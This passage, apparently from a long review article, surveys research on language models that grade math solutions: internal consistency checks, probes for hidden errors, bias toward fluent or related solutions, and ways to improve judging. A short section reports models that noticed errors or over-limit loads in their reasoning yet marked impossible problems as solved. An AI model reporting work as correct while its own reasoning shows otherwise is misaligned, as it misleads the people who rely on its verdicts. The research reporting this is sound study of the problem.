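The models could add 5 and 8, but they didn't compare their own 13 with the 16 in the text. To find out when the correct sum becomes available, Bertolazzi and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict the sum from the model's internal state at one layer. If a probe succeeds, the state at that layer contains the sum in a usable form.

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes could recover the correct sum only in the higher layers. The consistency heads that the researchers patched are in layers 12 and 13, so they run before the correct sum is fully available. The circuits the models use to calculate also consist mostly of connections in higher layers.

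In one experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues moved the result to where the check could use it. In "5 + 8 = 16", the model is already predicting the next digit at the "1", so the late layers there should contain the correct 3, even though the text continues with a 6. They took the state at the "1" from layer 22 and added it to the state in layer 1 at the next position, where the wrong 6 stands. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's score on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to roughly 93%. Its score on errors in the calculation alone did not fall much, so the added state had not made the model reject everything.

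The same kind of patch greatly improved Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but helped Llama-3.2-3B only modestly. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the method's simplicity.

Differences between the models give the explanation mixed support. Phi-3-Mini caught by far the most consistent errors, and the probes could partly recover the correct sum from its middle layers, as the explanation predicts. But the probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that caught the fewest.

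The patch shows that these models would detect the error if the correct result arrived earlier, but not that late calculation makes the error impossible to detect. Qwen-2.5-1.5B still has a few layers after layer 22, where a model could in principle learn to compare the calculated result with the written one. A model could also write the sum out again before its verdict, which would make the result available from the first layer.

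A further reason for caution is that a circuit can explain a model's correct answers but little about its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with the full models separately on correct answers and on errors. In one task, GPT-2 small (a much older model) had to complete a sentence with the right name. Four circuits gave the same answer as the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong.

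Bertolazzi and colleagues derived the circuits in *The Validation Gap* only from pairs that the models had judged correctly. The patches on consistent errors, where the models failed, are therefore stronger evidence.

### Reading errors from a model's internal state

Another study, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), found the correct result inside a model that was getting sums wrong. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They recorded its internal state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. The 800 sums were balanced between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong.

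Some probes were trained to predict the first digit that the model would write, and others to predict the correct first digit. In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. So the correct digit was usually recoverable even when the model was about to write a different one.

One of the best probes was also among the simplest. It treats the ten digits as positions around a clock face, projects the internal state onto a plane and measures its angle θ:

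digit = 10 × θ ÷ 2π

A probe designed to read the digit off a straight line failed, which suggests that the model stores digits roughly in a circle, where half a turn, for example, gives a 5.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could recover each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding, they should have been able to predict the sum there too, but they could do so only in much later layers. The researchers still think the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result, and that the model itself may fail to make full use of it.

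Detectors could tell whether the model was about to make an error, either by comparing the predicted digit with the correct one or by using a single probe trained to detect errors. Most were more than 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. On word problems that needed only addition, accuracy was 80% to 90%. A detector trained only on bare sums was about 85% accurate on the word problems, so the model seems to represent numbers in much the same way in both settings.

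The information helped the model much less than it helped the probe. When a detector flagged a step, the researchers told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. Even with the best wording, the model corrected only 11.8% of the 178 real errors flagged, though it kept its answer in all 22 correct steps flagged by mistake. Tyen and colleagues had found that models could often repair an error once told where it was, but that evidently doesn't hold for a model this small doing sums that are hard for it.

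The study used a different model and larger numbers, and its results support the claim that the correct result appears late. It doesn't test grading, because Gemma was writing its own results and was given no other solution to check.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) applied probes to whole solutions and to models of up to 72 billion parameters. The probes predicted from a model's internal state whether its solution would end in a wrong answer. On new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored a wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a correct one about 95% of the time. The model's text showed little sign of the errors. When asked to rate its confidence, the model averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

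Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problem more than any error in the working. For several models, wrong solutions still looked more suspicious than correct solutions to the same problem. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the study, there was no clear difference, but that comparison covered only 14 problems.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the solutions, and failed. When they blended equal parts of the internal states from a correct and a wrong solution, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy dropped from 65% to zero. The 81-point gain in *The Validation Gap* came from an experiment with a different aim, in which Bertolazzi and colleagues moved one specific number to where a comparison could use it. Yuan and colleagues were trying to improve an entire line of reasoning, and a general signal that something is wrong doesn't contain the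 correct next step.

### Continuing from a wrong step

Larger models are much less likely to build on a false calculation. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models each finish partial solutions to 100 grade-school problems. Each model worked on every problem twice, once from a correct beginning and once from a beginning in which a program had changed the result of one equation.

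In a second test, the program left the correct equation in place and added a sentence saying that the problem's author believed a false result. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Right answers after a correct start | Right answers after a false calculation | Change (points) | Change when the correct equation stays (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | −58 | −7 |
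| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | −35 | −17 |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | −29 | −2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | −25 | +2 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | −8 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | +1 | +1 |

A false calculation lowered the accuracy of the two smallest models by more than 50 points, but none of the large models dropped by more than 8. With only 100 problems per model, differences of a few points between the large models mean little. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to the results and found that resistance to such errors rises steeply with model size, though they had to guess the sizes of the closed models.

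The small models did far better when the correct equation was still there. This fits the idea that they handle a visible conflict between two numbers more easily than a false sum that stands alone. But a model can also copy the right number from the correct equation and ignore the false number, so the result isn't strong evidence for consistency heads.

The size of the error may matter too. Some false results were close to the correct answer, such as 42 + 14 = 54, but others were absurd, such as 40 − 7 = 89. Large models might recover less often from plausible errors such as 17 × 23 = 371. Aravindan and Kejriwal don't break down their results by the size of the error.

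Continuing a solution is also a different task from grading it. GPT-4o-mini took the 54 as given, halved it and answered 27 instead of 28. It might have rejected the same equation if it had been told to look for errors. Two other models recovered from 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes, then used the correct 33 without naming the error. Both continuations got full marks, but only Gemini's would have shown a teacher what was wrong.

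### Larger models and reasoning models

The direct evidence for consistency heads comes from four models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, which judged one-digit sums with one-word verdicts. Most judges in current use are far larger, and many reason in writing before they reply. Other research suggests that parts of the explanation also apply to these judges, but it shows some failures that need a different explanation.

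In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model checks its own work. They trained it on a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out one attempt after another and marks each as working or not. Lee and colleagues found 33 attention heads that attended to the target number when the model had reached it. Switching off as few as three of these heads disabled the check. The researchers also found similar components in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

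So this check also depends on matching numbers in the text. That is sensible for the puzzle, because the model has already written out its calculation and only has to compare the result with the target. But it doesn't catch a slip in the calculation. In a sample that Lee and colleagues print, the model tries 40 − 14 − 20, writes 40 − 14 as 10 and arrives at −10 instead of 6. It correctly writes that −10 is not the target of 28, then moves on without correcting the slip.

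The tests by Taşaltı and colleagues on long solutions give mixed evidence that judges rely on agreement between numbers. As that would predict, the two larger judges were more lenient when a wrong final answer was carried through the whole text, but the small R1-distill model was stricter. All three also ignored single changes in the middle, many of which a judge that compared all the numbers should have caught. Those misses probably have another cause, such as a tendency to trust a correct final answer.

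With thinking off, GPT-5.5 missed a high share of computational errors, which would also fit the explanation. But DeepSeek-V3.2 did not have a similarly high miss rate, and nobody has looked for consistency heads in either model.

Some larger models find the problem and still fail to report it. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives models flawed inputs and compares their reasoning with their final responses. Across five reasoning models, 46% of the errors identified in the reasoning were missing from the response.

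*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap in recent frontier models. Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them impossible because the load on a steel beam exceeded its collapse load. The models had to return several quantities and mark each problem as solved or not. In separate questions, they also had to calculate the collapse load.

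Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the limit almost perfectly, yet none of them rejected more than 2 of the 20 impossible beams, some of which were loaded 30% beyond collapse. Across the beam problems and a second type about spinning disks, the three models accepted 74 impossible designs. In 27 of those cases, all from the two Opus models, the reply contained either a statement that the load or speed was over the limit or a calculated limit below the given load or speed, but still reported the problem as solved.

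The order of layers can't explain those 27 replies, because the correct limit was already written down. The format may have contributed, because three of the four quantities for each beam were still valid after collapse and a single label had to cover all four. When Yang and Wang used a new set of problems and asked only whether a load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it received, with no false alarms. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design even when they had to give a full answer.

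## Judging by the text, and what solving the problem first changes

A judge that doesn't check the mathematics can still base its verdict on features of the writing, such as how smoothly a solution reads or whether it looks like the work of a strong model. These features are informative because strong models make fewer mistakes, but a judge can't use them to tell that 17 × 23 = 371 is wrong.

### The author's usual quality

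In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much verdicts depend on which model wrote the solution. Eight open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice questions. The same models then acted as judges. Each judge read two solutions to a problem and said whether both, only the first, only the second or neither was right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

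The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, classified 90% of the GSM8K pairs correctly, 74% of the AQUA-RAT pairs and 61% of the MATH pairs. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one of the two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct, Llama 3.1 70B classified 78% of the pairs correctly and Gemma 2 2B 28%.

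Stephan and colleagues then tried to predict each judge's accuracy from how well the judge and the two models that wrote the solutions solved problems of the same kind. A simple linear formula explained 85% to 93% of the variation. This is weaker evidence about judging ability than it looks, because they fitted the formula to one judge at a time. The judge's own solving score therefore took only three values, one for each collection of problems, and its effect can't be separated from the collection's difficulty. Models that are better at solving the problems also produce more pairs in which both solutions are right, the easiest case to judge.

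In pairs with only one correct solution, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge sometimes approached 100% when a much stronger model had written the correct solution. When the weaker model had written it, accuracy was often below 20%, which is worse than guessing. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and so mislead the judge.

Another possible explanation is that the problems a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong contain traps that strong models tend to miss. The judge could miss them too, and so choose the answer it would have given itself, regardless of style. These problems were also relatively rare, so some of the accuracies are based on few examples.

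The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts. One kind used only the sequence of parts of speech in the two solutions, which is the same whether a number is 371 or 391, and still predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts. Classifiers that used word frequencies predicted 71% to 76%. These classifiers can often predict a verdict without checking any mathematics, but this doesn't prove that the judge skipped it. Long, tangled solutions tend to belong to hard problems, where even a careful judge would reject more solutions. A judge that nearly always gives the same verdict is also easy to predict.

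A preference for solutions from stronger models does little harm if the aim is only to rank models. The larger judges consistently chose more solutions from the better model of a pair, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. But judges that rank models correctly can still give very unreliable scores. In *MathNet* (2026), four judges graded the same solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 to 35 olympiad problems. Their scores ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%, while human experts gave 46.8%. The four scores averaged 46.0%, very close to the experts' score, although the highest was 25 points above it.

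### Fluent reasoning and extra length

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how access to the reasoning behind an answer affects a judge. Each judge was given either the final answer alone or the answer with its author's full chain of reasoning. It had to reply at once with "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct, and "uncertain" otherwise.

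The clearest results for mathematics come from 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to MATH problems. The table shows how many of each the judges misjudged, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
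| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The two Qwen judges accepted far more wrong answers once they could see the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer, but it also began to reject correct ones. GPT-4o did very well both with and without the reasoning. This is hard to explain, because it accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers on the much easier GSM8K problems.

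Part of the change is reasonable, because a judge that sees only "25 notebooks" has to solve the whole problem without writing anything down, so "uncertain" may be justified. On 500 GSM8K answers, of which 470 were correct, Qwen3-8B rejected 112 correct answers without seeing the reasoning and only 1 when it saw it. But it also accepted more of the 30 wrong answers, going from 12 to 26. Because so few answers were wrong, its overall accuracy rose from 75% to 95% even though it lost most of its ability to detect errors.

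Good writing could sway strong judges too. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers to factual questions when it didn't see the model's reasoning, and 87% when it did.

To test fluency separately, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. With the sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. With the sentences at the end, the rates fell less, to 86% and 39%. Compared with the true sentences, four false ones lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate and slightly raised GPT-4o's.

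The stray facts about the Earth, which had no bearing on the answer, changed the verdict about as much as many real errors would. These were factual questions, though, and a judge might reasonably take such an interruption as a sign that the author had malfunctioned. A worked solution with a slip usually contains no such interruption, and Solution A reads as smoothly as a correct one.

Length can have a similar effect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, making the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases. GPT-4, the strongest judge of the time, did so in only 2.

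### Judging solutions by related models

A judge may also too readily accept solutions that resemble its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as a larger Qwen3 model) and those of unrelated models. Each wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

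To measure how useful a judge is, Lu and colleagues imagine a system that keeps asking for new solutions until the judge accepts one. The benefit is

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100, and a judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 solutions accepted, 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points over the model's 60%. If the judge still accepts 54 correct solutions but also accepts 28 wrong ones, only 66% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain drops to 6 points.

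Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from unrelated models. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning made models better at judging unrelated models' solutions but more likely to accept their own errors.

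Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves partly because they already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work has probably corrected the errors it can notice.

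They also found that judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were similar to their own. They interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but two similar models may simply make the same mistakes. A judge that also reads $23 as the price of all the calculators can solve the notebook problem itself, get 115 and approve solution C. Telling that judge to ignore style would not help, but using a judge from another model family might.

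### Solving first, or seeing an answer

The remedies that need no program are to have the judge solve the problem first or to give it the answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried both in 2023 because GPT-4 was misgrading solutions to elementary problems that it could solve. In one of their examples, GPT-4 solved the problem correctly when asked it separately but accepted a wrong answer when shown two solutions.

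"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weak models. GPT-4 saw every pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20. It made this mistake in 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when it was given a reference answer.

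GPT-4 had written the reference itself beforehand, without seeing the two answers. In the solve-first condition, the answers were already in the prompt while GPT-4 worked, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues report that it often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. This suggests that a judge should solve the problem in a separate run. But the test is tiny, and the difference between 6 and 3 misses could easily be chance. It also counted only misses, so we can't tell whether either method led GPT-4 to reject correct answers.

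Even so, instructing judges to solve the problem first became common. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges that compare two responses, includes a prompt in which the judge writes its own reference answer before it analyses the responses.

### Finding the wrong step with a reference solution

A reference answer makes it easy to see that solution A is wrong, but not to find the error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar asked six models to identify the first wrong step in flawed solutions, with and without a full reference solution. The flawed solutions were 1,002 student attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 solutions to harder problems from PRM800K.

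In a third condition, the model first used the reference to write a corrected version of the flawed solution, keeping the student's method and changing as little as possible. It then compared the two. The table shows how often each model named the right step.

| Judge | Grade school: no reference | Reference | Corrected version | PRM800K: no reference | Reference | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
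| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Picking a step at random would locate the error 18.3% of the time on the grade-school attempts and 9.5% on PRM800K. The reference helped in all but one case. Even with it, no model located more than about 64% of the errors in the grade-school attempts or half of those in PRM800K.

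A student's solution can be hard to compare with the reference because the steps often differ. For the notebook problem, the reference might subtract the cost of the calculators from $500 and then divide by $20. A student could instead work out how many packs $500 would buy, then subtract the number given up to pay for the calculators. The two solutions would share few intermediate numbers. A corrected version of the student's solution uses the same method as the original, so the first difference between them should be the error. Providing this corrected version gave Llama 3 70B, the weakest general model, another 12 points on the student attempts. LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, gained almost nothing.

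This method can fail even with a strong solver. On the student attempts, Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with a reference than without one, and worse still with a corrected version, where it scored barely above chance. The researchers found that it often left the student's error in place and then made further false deductions to reach the reference answer. In one case, it solved the faulty step correctly when given that step as a separate problem. In a manual check, only about 70% of its corrected solutions were right, compared with over 93% for most of the other models.

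Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between whether a model solved a problem and whether it located the error in a flawed solution to it. The similarity between the reference solution and the student's solution up to the error was a much better predictor. All the solutions in the study were wrong, so it did not measure how often models report errors in correct ones.

References also have to be written carefully. Dekoninck and colleagues had to rewrite most of their marking schemes for the 2026 US olympiad by hand. Even afterwards, they found that small wording problems had often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks.

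### Free reasoning, structured reasoning and checking each step

Reasoning before grading may not always help a judge as much as the improvement from 14 failures to 6 suggests. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges on two collections of competition solutions with human marks. When judges reasoned without a prescribed structure, their marks often became less consistent, and agreement with the human marks didn't change significantly. Prescribing a structure restored the consistency and often improved agreement, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

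These results are compatible with those from 2023. In the 2023 work, GPT-4 was judging whether short answers to elementary questions were right, and any real calculation was likely to help. A mark for an olympiad proof also depends on how serious the judge rates a gap to be, and with free reasoning that rating can vary each time for the same gap.

The most dependable method in the study was a single prompt that told the judge to compare the solution with a reference. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them. More elaborate systems, such as a debate between several judges, did consistently worse than simpler methods. *Mixture of Graders* tests 13 methods on the same kind of material and also finds that comparison with a reference is the best default, though at least one other method did better on 76% of the problems. That figure exaggerates the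 potential gain from choosing a method for each problem, because with 13 noisy methods, one will usually beat the default by luck.

Another way to impose structure is to check one step at a time. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) send each step to the judge in a separate call. Each call includes the whole solution, but the judge decides only whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The solution passes if every step passes. The judge also gets a list of typical errors, such as circular reasoning or a guess presented as a conclusion.

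They tested the two ideas separately on solutions to 204 competition problems. The scores are F1 in the usual statistical sense, the harmonic mean of the share of rejected solutions that are flawed and the share of flawed solutions the judge rejects.

| Judge | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution with error list | Step by step with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
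| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The error list and the step-by-step procedure both usually helped, and the list helped more for every judge except o1-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained almost nothing from separate steps once it had the list.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better judgement and how much from greater strictness. Human experts found flaws in 88 of the 146 solutions to problems with a final answer. A judge that rejected all 146 would have an F1 of 2 × 88 ÷ (146 + 88), or about 75%, which is close to the best result for judging whole solutions. Checking each step separately could therefore raise the score even if it adds false alarms.

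The study also provides little evidence about arithmetic. Guo and colleagues left calculation errors off the list because they expected calls to outside tools to deal with them. Such errors were also rare in their data, where logical fallacies and guesses made up about 94% of the main faults in the flawed solutions.

### Rechecks that confirm

Reasoning models already redo many of their own calculations in words. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this catches an error. They had GPT-5 label every passage in which four open models, solving competition problems, went back to a result they had already stated. About 85% to 95% of these rechecks only confirmed the result. In a sample of 1,000 passages, a human expert found 482 rechecks, of which 54 (11%) had corrected an error.

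If 95% of the results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them, so a high share of confirmations is not a fault in itself. For judging, the important measure is how often a recheck confirms a wrong result. These figures don't measure that, because GPT-5's instructions put rechecks that approved a false result in the same class as those that approved a true one.

The rare corrections have some value. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they could detect, telling the model that the result needed no further checking, solutions became 11% to 13% shorter and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. When they interrupted only rechecks of a kind that had seldom found errors, accuracy hardly changed. The share of useful rechecks varies with the material. Of about 10,000 rechecks they collected from older competition problems, roughly 30% had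 found an error.

### When a recomputation is independent of the text

A judge may write "Let me verify: 17 × 23 = 371, correct" without having calculated anything, even though the product is 391. A language model continues the text it is given, so it can copy 371 from the solution. The internal studies of small models suggest that the match between the copied number and the original could then count as a successful check. GPT-4 repeating the errors it was grading and Qwen2.5-72B-Math making faulty corrections are examples of the same failure in larger models.

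A recomputation in words is most independent when the stated result isn't in the judge's prompt. If a solution gives 371 for 17 × 23, the judge can calculate 17 × 23 from a fresh prompt that contains neither 371 nor the rest of the solution, and the two numbers can then be compared. For a whole problem, the judge writes its own solution before it receives the one under review. Writing out the intermediate steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, 340 + 51 = 391) also helps because the model can't copy them from the solution, although it may still change them to match a total in its prompt.

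Stephan and colleagues first had a model judge which of two solutions was correct. They compared this with having the same model solve the problem by itself, then taking a majority vote among its answer and the answers from the two solutions. For all four of the larger models, the vote was on average at least as accurate as judging.

Separate work has its own errors. Suppose that a judge solves a share s of the problems correctly and rejects every solution whose final answer differs from its own. It will then reject a share 1 − s of the correct answers. It will accept a wrong answer only if it makes a mistake and arrives at the same wrong answer. If q is the chance that its mistake matches, then

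false alarms = 1 − s

misses = (1 − s) × q

If the judge solves 90% of problems correctly (s) and its wrong answers match the solution's wrong answer 30% of the time (q), it rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones. In practice it will accept more wrong answers, because they are concentrated on hard problems, where s is lower. Reading the solution first raises q, since the judge may copy the error. Using a judge from the same model family as the solution's author also raises q, since it may misread the problem in the same way even if it never sees the solution.

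The two kinds of recomputation also catch different errors. A judge that solves the notebook problem correctly will reject solutions A, B and C but pass D. A judge that redoes each written calculation will find the slips in A and D but pass B and C.

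## Conditions that the solution ignores

Every calculation in solution B is correct, but the solution is wrong because it leaves out the packs of 5. To notice this, a judge has to list the problem's conditions itself and test the answer against each one. The error in solution A is easier to find because the false product appears in the text, and the judge only has to check it.

### A condition that the problem doesn't state

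Sometimes the condition isn't written in the problem either. Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024), in *U-MATH*, print a university calculus problem about a particle that moves along a line. Its position at time t is

s(t) = 2t³ − 3t² − 12t + 8

and the student has to say when it speeds up and when it slows down. The velocity is 6t² − 6t − 12, which is zero at t = −1 and t = 2. The acceleration is 12t − 6, which is zero at t = ½. The particle speeds up whenever the two have the same sign, and this happens between −1 and ½ and again after 2.

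A student who stops there has correctly differentiated, solved both equations and compared the signs. But time starts at zero in the reference solution, so the interval from −1 to ½ shortens to 0 to ½, and the time before −1, when the particle would have been slowing down, drops out. The problem's author reported that students often overlook this.

The printed problem describes s(t) as a position but doesn't include the condition that t can't be negative, so a judge without the reference answer would have to supply that condition itself. The judge might also reasonably reject it, since a particle can have a position before t = 0. Chernyshev and colleagues give the example as a student error and don't report how often judges miss it.

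### Solutions with steps deleted

In the second part of C2-Faith, Mittal and Arike created omissions by deleting steps from the same 450 correct solutions in which they had planted wrong steps. They randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution. At the median length of 13 steps, this removed 1, 3, 4 or 6 steps.

The judges rated how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference ratings, for which it also received the original solution and the deleted steps. The table gives the average ratings.

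| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges still rated the solutions about 3 out of 4. Their ratings fell as more steps were removed, but they were poor at telling which solutions were damaged most. At 70% deletion, the rank correlation with the reference ratings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

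The reference ratings come from a language model that was also one of the judges, so they are a weak standard for measuring how generous the judges were. Comparing GPT-4.1 with itself is more informative. At 70% deletion, it gave a rating of 2.95 when given only the shortened solution and 2.17 when also given the missing text. The shortened solution was the same both times, so GPT-4.1 evidently failed to infer from it how much had been deleted.

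Even with the deleted steps in view, 2.17 is a fairly lenient rating. Many of the steps were probably easy to fill in, and a human marker might not mind that they were missing either. Ignoring a condition is more serious, because a reader who applies it gets a different answer.

### Telling the judge what to look for

Omissions are easier to find when the judge knows to look for them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes. The explanations weren't mathematical, but the errors were planted in much the same way. The researchers took a sound explanation, deleted a sentence that the judgement depended on, and smoothed over the gap. In other copies they negated a claim, which produced a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

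They then tried three prompts. The first asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check whether a premise needed for the conclusion was missing.

| Prompt | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Sound explanations rejected |
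|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

The list more than doubled the share of omissions caught and added no false alarms. With the third prompt, which was aimed at omissions, the judge caught a few more but rejected many more sound explanations. If 20 of 100 explanations had a missing premise and the other 80 were sound, the judge with the list would catch about 16 of the 20 and reject 16 sound ones. With the third prompt, it would catch 18 and reject 40 sound ones, which is 12 more false alarms for each additional omission caught.

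The list named exactly the errors the researchers had planted, an advantage a real list would lack. Even so, the result fits Naik and colleagues' findings on prompts for judging olympiad proofs.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking a better one. In a separate test, Park and colleagues gave a model each explanation five times. It detected the contradictions every time but the omissions in only 28% of the calls. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five calls, so a majority vote would have made little difference.

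People also found omissions hard to detect. In a study of 800 participants who each read one explanation, 39% of those given an omission reported an error, compared with 69% for contradictions, 66% for invented details and about 16% for sound explanations. Park and colleagues suggest that readers can identify a contradiction in the text but have to infer an omission. They also mention that readers may have thought the missing premise too obvious to state, in which case some of the misses were reasonable judgements about how much an explanation should spell out.

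### Requirements that the problem never set

A judge that looks for conditions may also find ones that don't exist. In the notebook problem, the school spends the rest of its money on notebooks. A judge could take this to mean that the school must spend every dollar, and reject the correct answer because $9 is left over. No answer would be right under that reading, because notebooks are $4 each and 109 is not a multiple of 4.

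Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied this kind of false alarm in code review. Without running any code, five models judged whether a short Python program met a written requirement. The test covered more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. One prompt asked for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the verdict was no.

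The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs rejected and the second is the share of faulty programs accepted.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
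| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
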